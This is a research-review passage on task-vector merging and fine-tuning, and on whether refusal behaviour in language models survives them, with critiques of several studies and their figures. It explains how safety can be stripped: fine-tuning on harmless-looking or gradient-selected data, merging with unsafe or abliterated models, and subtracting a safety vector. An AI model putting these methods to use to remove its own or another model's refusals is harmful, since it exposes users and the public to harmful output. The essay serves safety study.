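In a merge that failed, Zhu added six task vectors to the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 1.5 times their normal strength. The coding specialist scored about 0.9 on a coding test, while the merged models scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in three runs. The original model scored 0.96, so the test can detect a collapse but not an improvement in coding. Removing the entire interaction term at the latest layer tested did not change any of the three merged scores.

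That intervention acted only at the end of the prompt, so the term could have formed again as the model wrote its answer. Zhu therefore removed it at every position and every generation step, so the model used only the sum of the six separate effects. The scores were then between 0.25 and 0.39, and two of the three runs got worse. In a 7-billion-parameter model with three updates at double strength, removing the term a single time recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

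Some results outside the planned test were mixed. Removing a quarter of the interaction term throughout the model raised the coding score in all three runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, but made the model worse at predicting the specialist's answers. Removing the whole term at an early layer helped in two runs and hurt in the third. Neither change came close to repairing the model consistently, but the results don't rule out that the interaction causes some of the damage.

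Weakening the updates did reduce the losses. For the larger model, Zhu reports average coding losses of 30.2% at double strength, 14.7% at 1.5 times and 10.5% at normal strength. Zhu concludes that the displacements produced by the separate updates cause the collapse, and that the interaction term accompanies the collapse but doesn't cause it. Zhu reached this interpretation after seeing the data, but it fits both interventions.

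It also fits a comparison of merging methods on the six-update merge, where the method with the best coding score had the highest interaction ratio:

| Method | Coding score | Interaction ratio | Distance from specialists' internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 93% | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 77% | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 64% | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 68% | 44.7 |

The reversal is partly an artefact, because each method alters the updates before adding them and so has its own additive prediction. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four methods, their ratios were almost identical and couldn't be used to tell which merge was better. The reversal also didn't recur in the larger model. The distance between internal states ranked the methods correctly in the most degraded merges at both sizes, although the ranking covers only four methods.

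Two other groups reached compatible results without experimentally changing the interaction. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, compared the internal states of eight separately fine-tuned Qwen models before merging them in pairs. The distance between two models' states correlated significantly with the loss from merging them for four of five merging methods. None of four measures of conflict between the weights, including cosine, correlated significantly with that loss for any method. The 28 pairs are far from independent because they share eight models. But geometry gives a reason to expect some connection, because if two models' states are a distance d apart, any merged state must be at least d/2 away from one of them.

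Lee and colleagues built a merging method that removes changes on which the task vectors disagree. Applying it to their failed merge of maths and coding updates restored the average benchmark score to 67.8, no better than shrinking the whole averaged update to the same small size. Most of the recovery therefore came from making the update smaller, though the selective method did better on coding tests, so the choice of weights still mattered there.

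### Large side effects with little interaction

In Zhu's six-update merge, the separate effects added up to enough to break the model. The same could happen to refusals, as it did in the toy model, where two updates together pushed the refusal score below zero. That is possible even if the interaction ratio is zero throughout. A developer would need to track how far each update moves the answers to harmful requests, including movements too small to change any single test result.

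The code+math merge in Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that such movements occur. Neither update was trained on the safety dataset, yet together they shifted the model's first-word probabilities on safety prompts by 0.047, a third of the shift on code prompts. The interaction ratio on safety prompts was only 4.2%, so adding the two separate effects predicts most of the shift. The ratio doesn't show how much of the shift came from the coding update alone, or whether the shift made the model more or less likely to refuse.

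## Do safety behaviours survive merging like other skills?

The argument for re-running only the tax tests assumes that safety dispositions behave like any other task. If so, a developer should be able to add safety to a model the same way as coding or image recognition, and it should survive when other updates are added. Several groups have tried this and counted the harmful answers. They found that refusal is fairly easy to change by adding and subtracting task vectors. But most of the successes repaired a model that fine-tuning had already made less safe, so they are poor evidence that fine-tuning leaves safety unchanged.

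### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, set out to repair models that had become less safe during ordinary fine-tuning. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, and made an unsafe copy by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. The safety vector is the difference between the two:

s = θ_safe − θ_unsafe

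They could have subtracted the weights from before safety training instead, but that difference would also contain whatever the model had learned about being helpful.

They then fine-tuned the chat model on five ordinary datasets (instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and maths) and added half of s to each result. For the LoRA models, the average share of harmful answers on three existing question sets fell from 18.6% to 6.2%, or to 5.1% if they first thinned the task vector with DARE. The original chat model gave harmful answers about 1.5% of the time. With full fine-tuning, they report a drop from 9.2% to 1.5%. Scores on the fine-tuned tasks fell by an average of 2.4% of their value with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

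The method assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to s, so that adding s cancels the damage. The results fit that assumption, but adding s could also produce them by creating a new tendency to refuse without undoing the damage. The repair was much less complete in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, LoRA models gave harmful answers 53.6% of the time before the repair and 27.4% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

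*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of composability with a method called MergeAlign. The method adds two vectors at full strength to the base model Llama-3-8B, which has had no safety training. One vector is the weight change that turns the base model into a specialist in medicine or finance, and the other is the change that turns it into Meta's general-purpose instruction-tuned model. In the table, skill is the average score on five benchmarks for the subject, and safety is the percentage of answers that a classifier rated safe on a set of risky prompts.

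| Model | Medical skill | Safety | Financial skill | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Specialist | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Merged | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

The merged models are as safe as the instruction-tuned model and almost as skilled as the specialists. Training the medical specialist directly on safety preferences did worse. It reached 81.5% safety with a LoRA adapter and 89.6% with full fine-tuning, and both versions lost more medical skill than the merge did. This is probably the best evidence that safety can be merged like other skills.

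Some individual benchmark scores changed more than the averages, though. Adding the alignment vector lowered the finance specialist's score on one question-answering benchmark from 74.4 to 67.6 and raised its score on another from 65.6 to 74.3. Under weight disentanglement, the alignment vector shouldn't have changed the specialist's answers to financial questions. The method also failed on one of the two further specialists that Thakkar and colleagues tried. It made a Qwen coding model safer with little loss of performance, but it made a Qwen maths model worse at maths and less safe. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

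### Repairing safety by shrinking the update

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, didn't need a safety vector. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on an ordinary task and then averaged its weights with those from before the fine-tuning:

(1 − λ)θ_before + λθ_after = θ_before + λτ

As the right-hand side shows, the merged model is the original model plus a fraction λ of the task vector. This procedure only makes the update smaller, without adding any safety.

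These results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Harmful answers" is the percentage of the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI that produced a harmful answer, which was 1.2% for the original model. The task scores measure similarity to reference answers for medicine and tool use, and accuracy for the other two tasks.

| Task | Score, fine-tuned | Score, merged | Harmful answers, fine-tuned | Harmful answers, merged |
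|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8 | 69.2 | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Medicine | 57.1 | 57.4 | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Code | 74.2 | 75.3 | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.9 | 92.7 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

The repair did not reduce this model's skill on any of the four tasks. With Gemma and Qwen models, safety generally changed less, and any loss of skill was slight. So the last part of the update seems to have added harmful answers without adding skill. Developers can often keep most of what a model learned from fine-tuning while undoing most of the side effects.

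This gives less support for skipping safety tests. The full update, which a company would normally ship, wasn't local. Farn and colleagues also chose λ by the task score, which turned out to be a poor guide to safety. For the medical model, they also tried DARE and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The three merged models had nearly the same medical score (57.4 to 57.9), but the model made by plain averaging gave harmful answers to 4.1% of the requests, compared with 23.4% for DARE and 24.3% for SLERP. The developer would have to run the safety tests to find the safest one.

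### Dispositions that move in opposite directions

These experiments measure safety almost entirely by whether models give harmful answers. The results look different when researchers also measure something closer to honesty, such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged models from before and after instruction tuning, the stage that makes a model follow requests and usually includes its safety training. Instruction tuning had made the models overconfident. On a set of hard science questions, the average confidence of Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, without a matching rise in accuracy. Merging in some of the older weights reversed much of the overconfidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning tasks,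 moving the weights only 10% of the way back to the older model cut the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.198 to 0.074 and barely changed accuracy.

Moving the weights in the direction that improved calibration also made the models more toxic, while their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. So there may be no single "safety vector" for a tax update to be orthogonal to. A vector derived from refusals covers only refusals, and a developer would need separate evidence for other safety behaviours.

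Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* that merging models to fit human preferences can cause local breakdowns in what the models write, even when overall performance seems to improve. They tested sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### When refusal displaces harm grading

A merge can also preserve one safety behaviour and lose another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. One learned to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). They then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods. All figures in the table are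 percentages.

| Model | Grades correctly | Refuses attacks | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived well under every merging method, but grading was almost entirely lost. The two task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so by the usual standard they were near-orthogonal and should have merged without interfering with each other.

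Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the vectors' relative lengths. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. Plain averaging halves both, but half of the refusal vector is still longer than the whole grading vector. TIES favours the larger update even more strongly because it trims and elects signs by size, and it chose the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. MergeAlign's success also fits this explanation. Its merged models were about equally far from the specialist and from the instruction-tuned model. Because the merge adds both vectors in full, the merged model's distance from each of these models is the length of the other model's vector, so the two vectors must have been about equally long.

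The difference in size was partly due to the training data, which had about 262,000 examples for refusal and 9,000 for grading. The researchers retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which sharply reduced the number of large weight changes, and repeated the merges. Grading accuracy was still only 10.5% with plain averaging and SLERP, and 0.4% with TIES. DARE with TIES raised it to 20.0%, but the merged model refused only 29.2% of attacks, practically the same as the original model, so it had lost nearly all the effect of the refusal training.

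The rerun gives the size explanation mixed support. Changing the amount of refusal data changed which behaviour survived under one method. But if size were the only cause, grading should also have recovered somewhat under the other three, and it didn't. The comparison is harder to interpret because the new refusal specialist refused only 77.0% of attacks on its own, compared with 88.0% for the original. Choudhary and colleagues point out that merging the original pair after rescaling their vectors to the same length would be a better test, and leave it to future work.

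An even simpler control would be to add half of the grading vector to the original model, without the refusal vector. If grading accuracy fell to about 12% there too, the loss would come from weakening the grading update rather than from interference by the refusal update. Comparing the merges with the full-strength specialist can't separate these two causes.

It is also doubtful that the merged models had lost the ability to recognise harm. Random guessing among four equally common grades would be right about a quarter of the time. The original model scored 0.3%, so it was probably not answering with a grade, and the same could be true of the merged models. The model made by plain averaging refused 81% of attacks but only 19% of harmless prompts, so it must have told many of them apart. It may have refused harmful prompts when the test expected a number.

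Choudhary and colleagues also identified the attention heads (the units that move information between words) that each specialist needed, by switching off as many as they could without hurting its performance. The grading specialist needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal specialist needed 63. They had 46 in common, about as many as two random sets of those sizes would share, so there was no sign that the near-orthogonal updates used separate heads. The merged model still relied on about half to two thirds of the heads needed for grading, yet grading didn't work.

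These results come from one small model, one pair of tasks and one choice of merging weights. A different ratio of the two vectors might preserve both behaviours. The study shows that near-orthogonality doesn't guarantee that two safety behaviours will survive a merge, but it doesn't show how common such failures are.

### What the grading update did by itself

The most important result in the table for locality comes from training without merging. The original model refused 28.7% of attacks, but after training on harm grading it refused 0.8%.

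This could be a severe loss of safety, but the model may instead be answering jailbreaks with grades, as it was trained to do with other prompts. An answer of "3" doesn't count as a refusal, even though it gives the attacker no help. Replying to every prompt with a number would also explain the model's perfect score on harmless prompts, since it would never refuse one. The original model's near-zero grading score suggests that training did change the format of the answers a great deal. Finding out which explanation is right would require reading the answers or checking them with a classifier for harmful content.

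Either way, the update had a large effect on refusals that the cosine did not predict. The cosine was slightly positive, so if it were a guide to the effect on refusals, training on grading should have made them slightly more common.

Grading and refusal both apply to harmful prompts, so their supports overlap, which means this isn't a fair test of weight disentanglement as defined. The result still matters to developers, because a safety team might make a harm-grading update to a product and would need to know what happened to refusals.

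### Merging with an unsafe model

Vector addition can also transfer a lack of safety. According to Choudhary and colleagues' summary of Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. Song and Zheng warn that anyone who has a safety vector can subtract it from a safe model to recover an unsafe one.

How harmful a merged model becomes depends partly on how strongly the unsafe model's vector is added. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* merges an unsafe model with a maths model and a coding model, and uses GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. For Gemma-2-9B, adding the three vectors at half strength gave a score of 1.75, and full strength gave 3.64. For Llama-3-8B, half strength already gave 3.63, so a developer can't assume that halving an unsafe update makes it harmless. The unsafe Gemma model was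 abliterated, whereas the unsafe Llama model was fine-tuned on uncensored data, so the difference may have little to do with the model family.

Safety seems to survive merging better when all the merged models are fairly safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports results for all ten pairings of five task-specific models derived from safety-trained Llama 2 models. The merged models almost never complied with requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The paper concludes that merging itself does not significantly compromise the safety that merged models inherit. This doesn't contradict Hammoud and colleagues, because none of the five models was deliberately unsafe.

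However, the test was easy. It used plain requests with no jailbreaks, and models that do well on AdvBench can do noticeably worse on other requests. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, the repaired reasoning model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of AdvBench requests and 6.4% of HEx-PHI requests.

### Do all task vectors contain some instruction-following?

If fine-tuning on any subject also changed how a model follows instructions, updates for unrelated subjects could all affect refusals, since refusing is one way of responding to an instruction. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* argues that task vectors share an instruction-following component, and that adding several vectors applies this component too many times.

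The paper's main evidence is a layer-by-layer comparison of the directions of two vectors, i and i + τ. The instruction vector i leads from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, and τ is the task vector from a further fine-tune. In an uncensored Llama model, the cosine between i and i + τ was above 0.95 in about 90% of the layers.

Much of that similarity comes from the way the comparison is set up, because i is part of both vectors. Suppose τ is exactly orthogonal to i and a third as long. The cosine is then

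1 / √(1 + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.95

So a task vector with no instruction-following component could produce the same result if it were short enough. Comparing τ itself with i would avoid this problem.

The paper also tests a remedy that gives less weight to layers where the cosine is high. When the researchers added maths and coding vectors to Gemma-2-9B at full strength, the remedy raised the maths score from 72.5% to 83.2% and the coding score from 57.9% to 62.8%. But the weights are spread evenly from almost 0 to 1, so on average they halve the update. Simply adding the vectors at half strength gave 83.5% and 64.6%, slightly better on both. The benefit at full strength may therefore come mostly from shrinking the update, as it did in Farn and colleagues' repairs.

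A second experiment is harder to explain by size. When the researchers subtracted the uncensored model's task vector to make other models safer, using only about a tenth of the layers, those with the lowest cosines, worked better than using them all. This suggests that the part of the vector responsible for harmful answers was concentrated in a few layers. It doesn't establish that the remaining layers contained instruction-following. Pulici and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia adapters is stronger evidence of a shared component because it measured the shared behaviour directly, but it tested question answering, not refusal.

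## Why can harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals if its direction looks unrelated?

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on medical questions raised the share of harmful answers from 1.2% to 38.9%. This is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move, because an update for an unrelated task should almost entirely miss those few. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, suggest that training starts at a right angle to those directions and then curves towards them. That is possible, but they didn't measure it. Ordinary tasks may instead use some of the directions that refusals depend on, which is a simpler explanation and fits most of the same evidence.

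### How much refusal is lost

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of 330 harmful instructions whose responses received the highest harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The models consistently complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so a test suite that concentrated on other subjects would have understated the damage.

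Later models have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two of them on Alpaca and measured how often they gave harmful answers to the same kind of instructions:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
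| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. After training on 256 additional safety examples, the Llama model gave no harmful answers, but fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 85.7%.

These runs also weakened the models' general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Qwen lost less than five points on the same test, but its refusals still collapsed.

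Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute much of the loss of safety to poor training settings. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with standard settings, 16.0% of harmful requests succeeded. Adjusting settings such as the batch size and the learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) cut this to 4.6% without making the model less useful. The choice of data also mattered. After training on 50,000 examples from a third instruction collection, ORCA, only 0.2% of harmful requests succeeded.

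Good settings don't solve the problem for every model. In the same study, the best settings still left success rates of 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.3% for Phi-3. *DataRx* (2026) reports substantial damage to a Mistral model even at a low learning rate, and finds that higher rates, which harm safety, also tend to improve accuracy on the new task. Developers can reduce the loss of refusals by adjusting the training settings, but they have to run safety tests to know whether the adjustment worked.

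### Why a random update should do little harm

Springer and colleagues begin with the reassuring argument. They measure the sensitivity of refusals with the Fisher information, which is the following average over safety prompts x and the model's own answers y:

F = average of ∇log π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)ᵀ

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. For a small update Δ, the loss of safety is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, which is Störk's formula with F in place of Σ. It measures how far the answer probabilities on safety prompts move from their old values. A small step changes those probabilities most along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and the first d of these eigenvectors span the sensitive subspace.

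Now suppose the update points in a random direction. On average, a fraction d/n of its squared length falls in the sensitive subspace, where n is the number of weights. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one ten-millionth of the squared length, or about 0.03% of the length. For a random update of length η, the expected loss of safety is

η² / (2n) × (the sum of F's eigenvalues)

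which shrinks as the model grows, provided η and the sum stay the same.

A large number of dimensions protects against a random update of fixed total length, but not against noise of a fixed size in every weight. Noise with standard deviation σ in every weight has a squared length of about nσ². Putting that into the formula cancels the n and leaves an expected loss of ½σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues. This is why one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, which added random noise to all of a model's weights, is not a counterexample. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model's refusals had disappeared while its usefulness was declining only slowly. This indicates that refusals can be more fragile than other skills even when the update is random.

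Fine-tuning updates aren't random. Springer and colleagues point to a pruning study by Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in which removing a selected 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect, as the reassuring argument predicts. The damage from removing selected weights shows only that harmful directions exist. It doesn't explain why training on maths problems or everyday instructions would move a model in those directions.

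### How a training path can curve towards refusal

Springer and colleagues explain the weakened refusals with three requirements, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let θ₀ be the weights of the safety-trained model, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ₀, and P the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the sensitive subspace.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
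2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first training step almost misses the sensitive subspace.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

The product Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. It appears when we expand the training path in powers of the training time t:

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

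The first term is the straight path that training would follow if the gradient never changed, and the second term bends that path. Under the condition, the straight part lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace, but the bend has a component inside it.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Weight a matters only for the new task and weight s only for refusals, and both start at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a + as. At the start, changing s has no effect on this loss, so training moves only a. But once a is above zero, lowering s reduces the loss too, and training begins to pull s down. If the loss of safety is 500s², the exact path gives these values:

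| Training time | a | s | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | −0.020 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | −0.081 | 3.3 |

Doubling the training time t multiplies the loss by about 16, because s moves in proportion to t² and the loss depends on s². At time 0.2, the cosine between the whole update and the direction of s is still only about −0.1, so most researchers would call them near-orthogonal.

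Springer and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this. Under their condition,

‖F^½ P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − terms of order t³

Squaring this drift gives the paper's main claim, a lower bound on the loss of safety that grows with t⁴. A developer watching a model's refusals during training would see almost no change at first, then a rapid failure.

### What the proof doesn't establish

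The bound on the drift is uninformative at the start of training, because its right-hand side is positive only after t exceeds about 2ε/γ. It becomes uninformative again once the terms of order t³ are large. The bound is useful only if t passes 2ε/γ well before those terms become large, and whether it does depends on quantities that Springer and colleagues don't estimate for any real model.

The step from drift to lost refusals has a more serious gap. The formula ½ ΔᵀFΔ has an error of order t³, which the proof omits. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the omitted error can be larger than the t⁴ result.

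The two-weight model shows that this can matter. Suppose the probability of refusing depends on a score equal to s + a²/2. At the start, a tiny change in a barely affects the score, so s is still the only sensitive direction and all three requirements hold. But along the training path a is about t and s is about −t²/2, so the two parts of the score cancel, and refusals hardly change even though the weights drift into the sensitive subspace. Real models are unlikely to cancel this closely, and if the score were s − a²/2, the two effects would add up instead. Still, the example shows that the condition doesn't guarantee a loss of refusals, which the paper calls "structurally inevitable".

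The paper also doesn't measure the curvature coupling γ. Springer and colleagues consider the second derivatives to require too much computation, which is true of the full matrix H, with its n² entries. But the condition needs only the product Hg, which one can estimate by comparing the gradient at θ₀ with the gradient after a small step along it. Without measuring γ, we know only that the effect in the theorem could happen to a model, not that it does. If the sensitive subspace rotates during training, the result also requires the coupling to exceed a constant that depends on how fast it rotates, and the paper doesn't measure that either.

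### The overlap score

The paper's experiments test a different quantity. After fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from compressed versions of the weight change and the Fisher information. They then compare it with how harmful the model's answers to 520 harmful requests are, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the harmfulness scores:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
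|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred school maths problems almost tripled the Qwen model's harmfulness score but hardly changed that of the Llama model with a LoRA adapter. Two of the Llama runs scored 0.01 points below the original model, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is not quite right.

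With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful examples, and for two datasets of bad medical and financial advice, than for the ordinary datasets. But it didn't separate the ordinary data from the selected Alpaca examples, which other researchers had picked by comparing gradients because they look harmless but damage safety. The score therefore failed the best available test of whether it can detect a harmless-looking dataset that damages safety. With LoRA, the score didn't track harmfulness.

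Even where the overlap score worked, it can't confirm that training followed the curved path. It is calculated from the final weight change, so it is high whether training moved into the sensitive subspace from the first step or turned towards it later. Like Störk's formula, it also grows with the square of the update's length, so larger updates could explain some of the separation between datasets.

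The Fisher information F is also less reliable for models that refuse confidently. If a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p, then F contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 99%, so a well-trained model looks insensitive to updates. If an update lowers the probability of refusing from 99% to 50%, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.10 between the old and new answer probabilities, but the true value is 0.64. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the largest eigenvalues for refusals roughly a hundred times smaller in most layers, even though the resulting models were easy to break.

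### Does safety have directions of its own?

Everything so far assumes that there is a set of safety directions that an update can move the weights along or avoid. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the weight change that turns a base model into its aligned version, or into a version trained only on safe responses. They then used the singular value decomposition to rank the directions in each layer by how far this training had moved the weights along them, and treated the top directions as the candidate safety subspace.

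They then fine-tuned the safe models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, and calculated how much of each update's squared length lay in the candidate subspace. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions included, just as it did for random directions. By this measure, both updates look unrelated to safety training, even though the second teaches the model to comply with harmful requests. Since the measure doesn't detect deliberate harmful training, it can't be used to show that a tax update is safe.

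The effects on behaviour were not random, however. In another experiment the training data were mostly maths with 20% harmful answers, and the researchers kept only part of the resulting update. These are their figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with harmfulness again on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Part of the update kept | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half the directions, chosen at random | 52% | 1.68 |
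| Half the directions, those that safety training moved most | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The directions that safety training used most have a large effect on maths ability as well as on harmfulness. When Ponkshe and colleagues removed those directions from the fine-tuning update, harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. They conclude that these are general learning directions and that no linear subspace contains safety alone.

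The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are a little less clear. Keeping a quarter of the directions gave 75% maths accuracy whether they were the top directions or random ones. Harmfulness was 1.56 with the top directions and 1.40 with the random ones, a small difference, but one we would expect if the top directions were more closely related to safety than to maths.

The researchers also compared the dominant directions of different updates. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, and the maths update and the harmful update overlapped most. If safety had a subspace of its own, the closest pair should have been the alignment update and the harmful update, since one strengthens refusals and the other weakens them. In the models trained only on safe responses, the maths update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did.

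A similar comparison of the models' internal states on harmless and harmful prompts showed no separate region for harmful ones. This evidence is weaker because two groups of points can spread along the same main directions and still lie on opposite sides of a line. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal states, and a comparison of main directions could easily miss it.

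If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, a useful update can't be orthogonal to safety. An update that avoided every direction important to refusals would also avoid directions needed for maths or tax. Defences that remove the safety-related part of an update would therefore also make it less useful.

*AsFT*, a 2025 workshop paper, gives another reason to distrust orthogonality as a sign of safety. In its experiments, moving a model's weights along the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to that difference quickly degraded it. This is less surprising given that near-orthogonality is normal for updates, including harmful ones.

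### Few directions, shared with other tasks

Springer and colleagues' argument assumes that refusals depend on a small number of directions. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that no directions are used only for safety. These claims are compatible because a few directions can be crucial to refusals even if they are also constantly used for other things.

There is decent evidence that refusals depend on few directions. Springer and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues of F dominate, but they estimated F from only 100 examples, which limits each matrix to at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues regardless of the model. Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from one general refusal example closely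 matches the gradient from a batch of them.

None of this tests whether maths or tax training avoids those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues don't answer that question either, because they looked at the directions in which safety training moved the weights most, and refusals may be more sensitive to changes in other directions. The obvious next experiment is to repeat their comparison with the Fisher-based subspace.

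I think direct overlap is probably the main cause, because instruction data consist almost entirely of answers. Training on them makes the model more likely to start answering any request, which competes with refusing. Guo and colleagues traced both tendencies through the layers of a fine-tuned model and found that the refusal signal was still there, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that models still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer refuse them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models also keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, which suggests that the safety training isn't erased. After a 100-example Alpaca run, ten safety examples were enough to bring Guo and colleagues' models back to zero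 harmful answers.

Two results don't fit so well. ORCA also consists of answers, yet it did almost no damage in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and they could not fully explain why. In the second result, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar in direction to those of openly harmful data. The model still gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a different selection method and a model that had received much more safety training, the supposedly safer examples did slightly worse than random ones. Gradient direction clearly doesn't fully explain the damage, but these results don't rule out direct overlap, because an example can look unlike harmful data and still push the model towards answering everything.

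Measuring refusals early in training could distinguish the two explanations. If the update pushes directly on the sensitive directions, the loss of safety should at first grow with the square of training time, so doubling the time would multiply it by 4. If the path starts at a right angle to those directions and then curves toward them, the factor should be closer to 16. Springer and colleagues report harmfulness only for finished models. The answer matters in practice because direct overlap would appear in the first gradient, so a developer could screen a tax dataset for it before training, whereas a curved path would pass that screening and damage refusals later.

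## What does emergent misalignment show about narrow updates?

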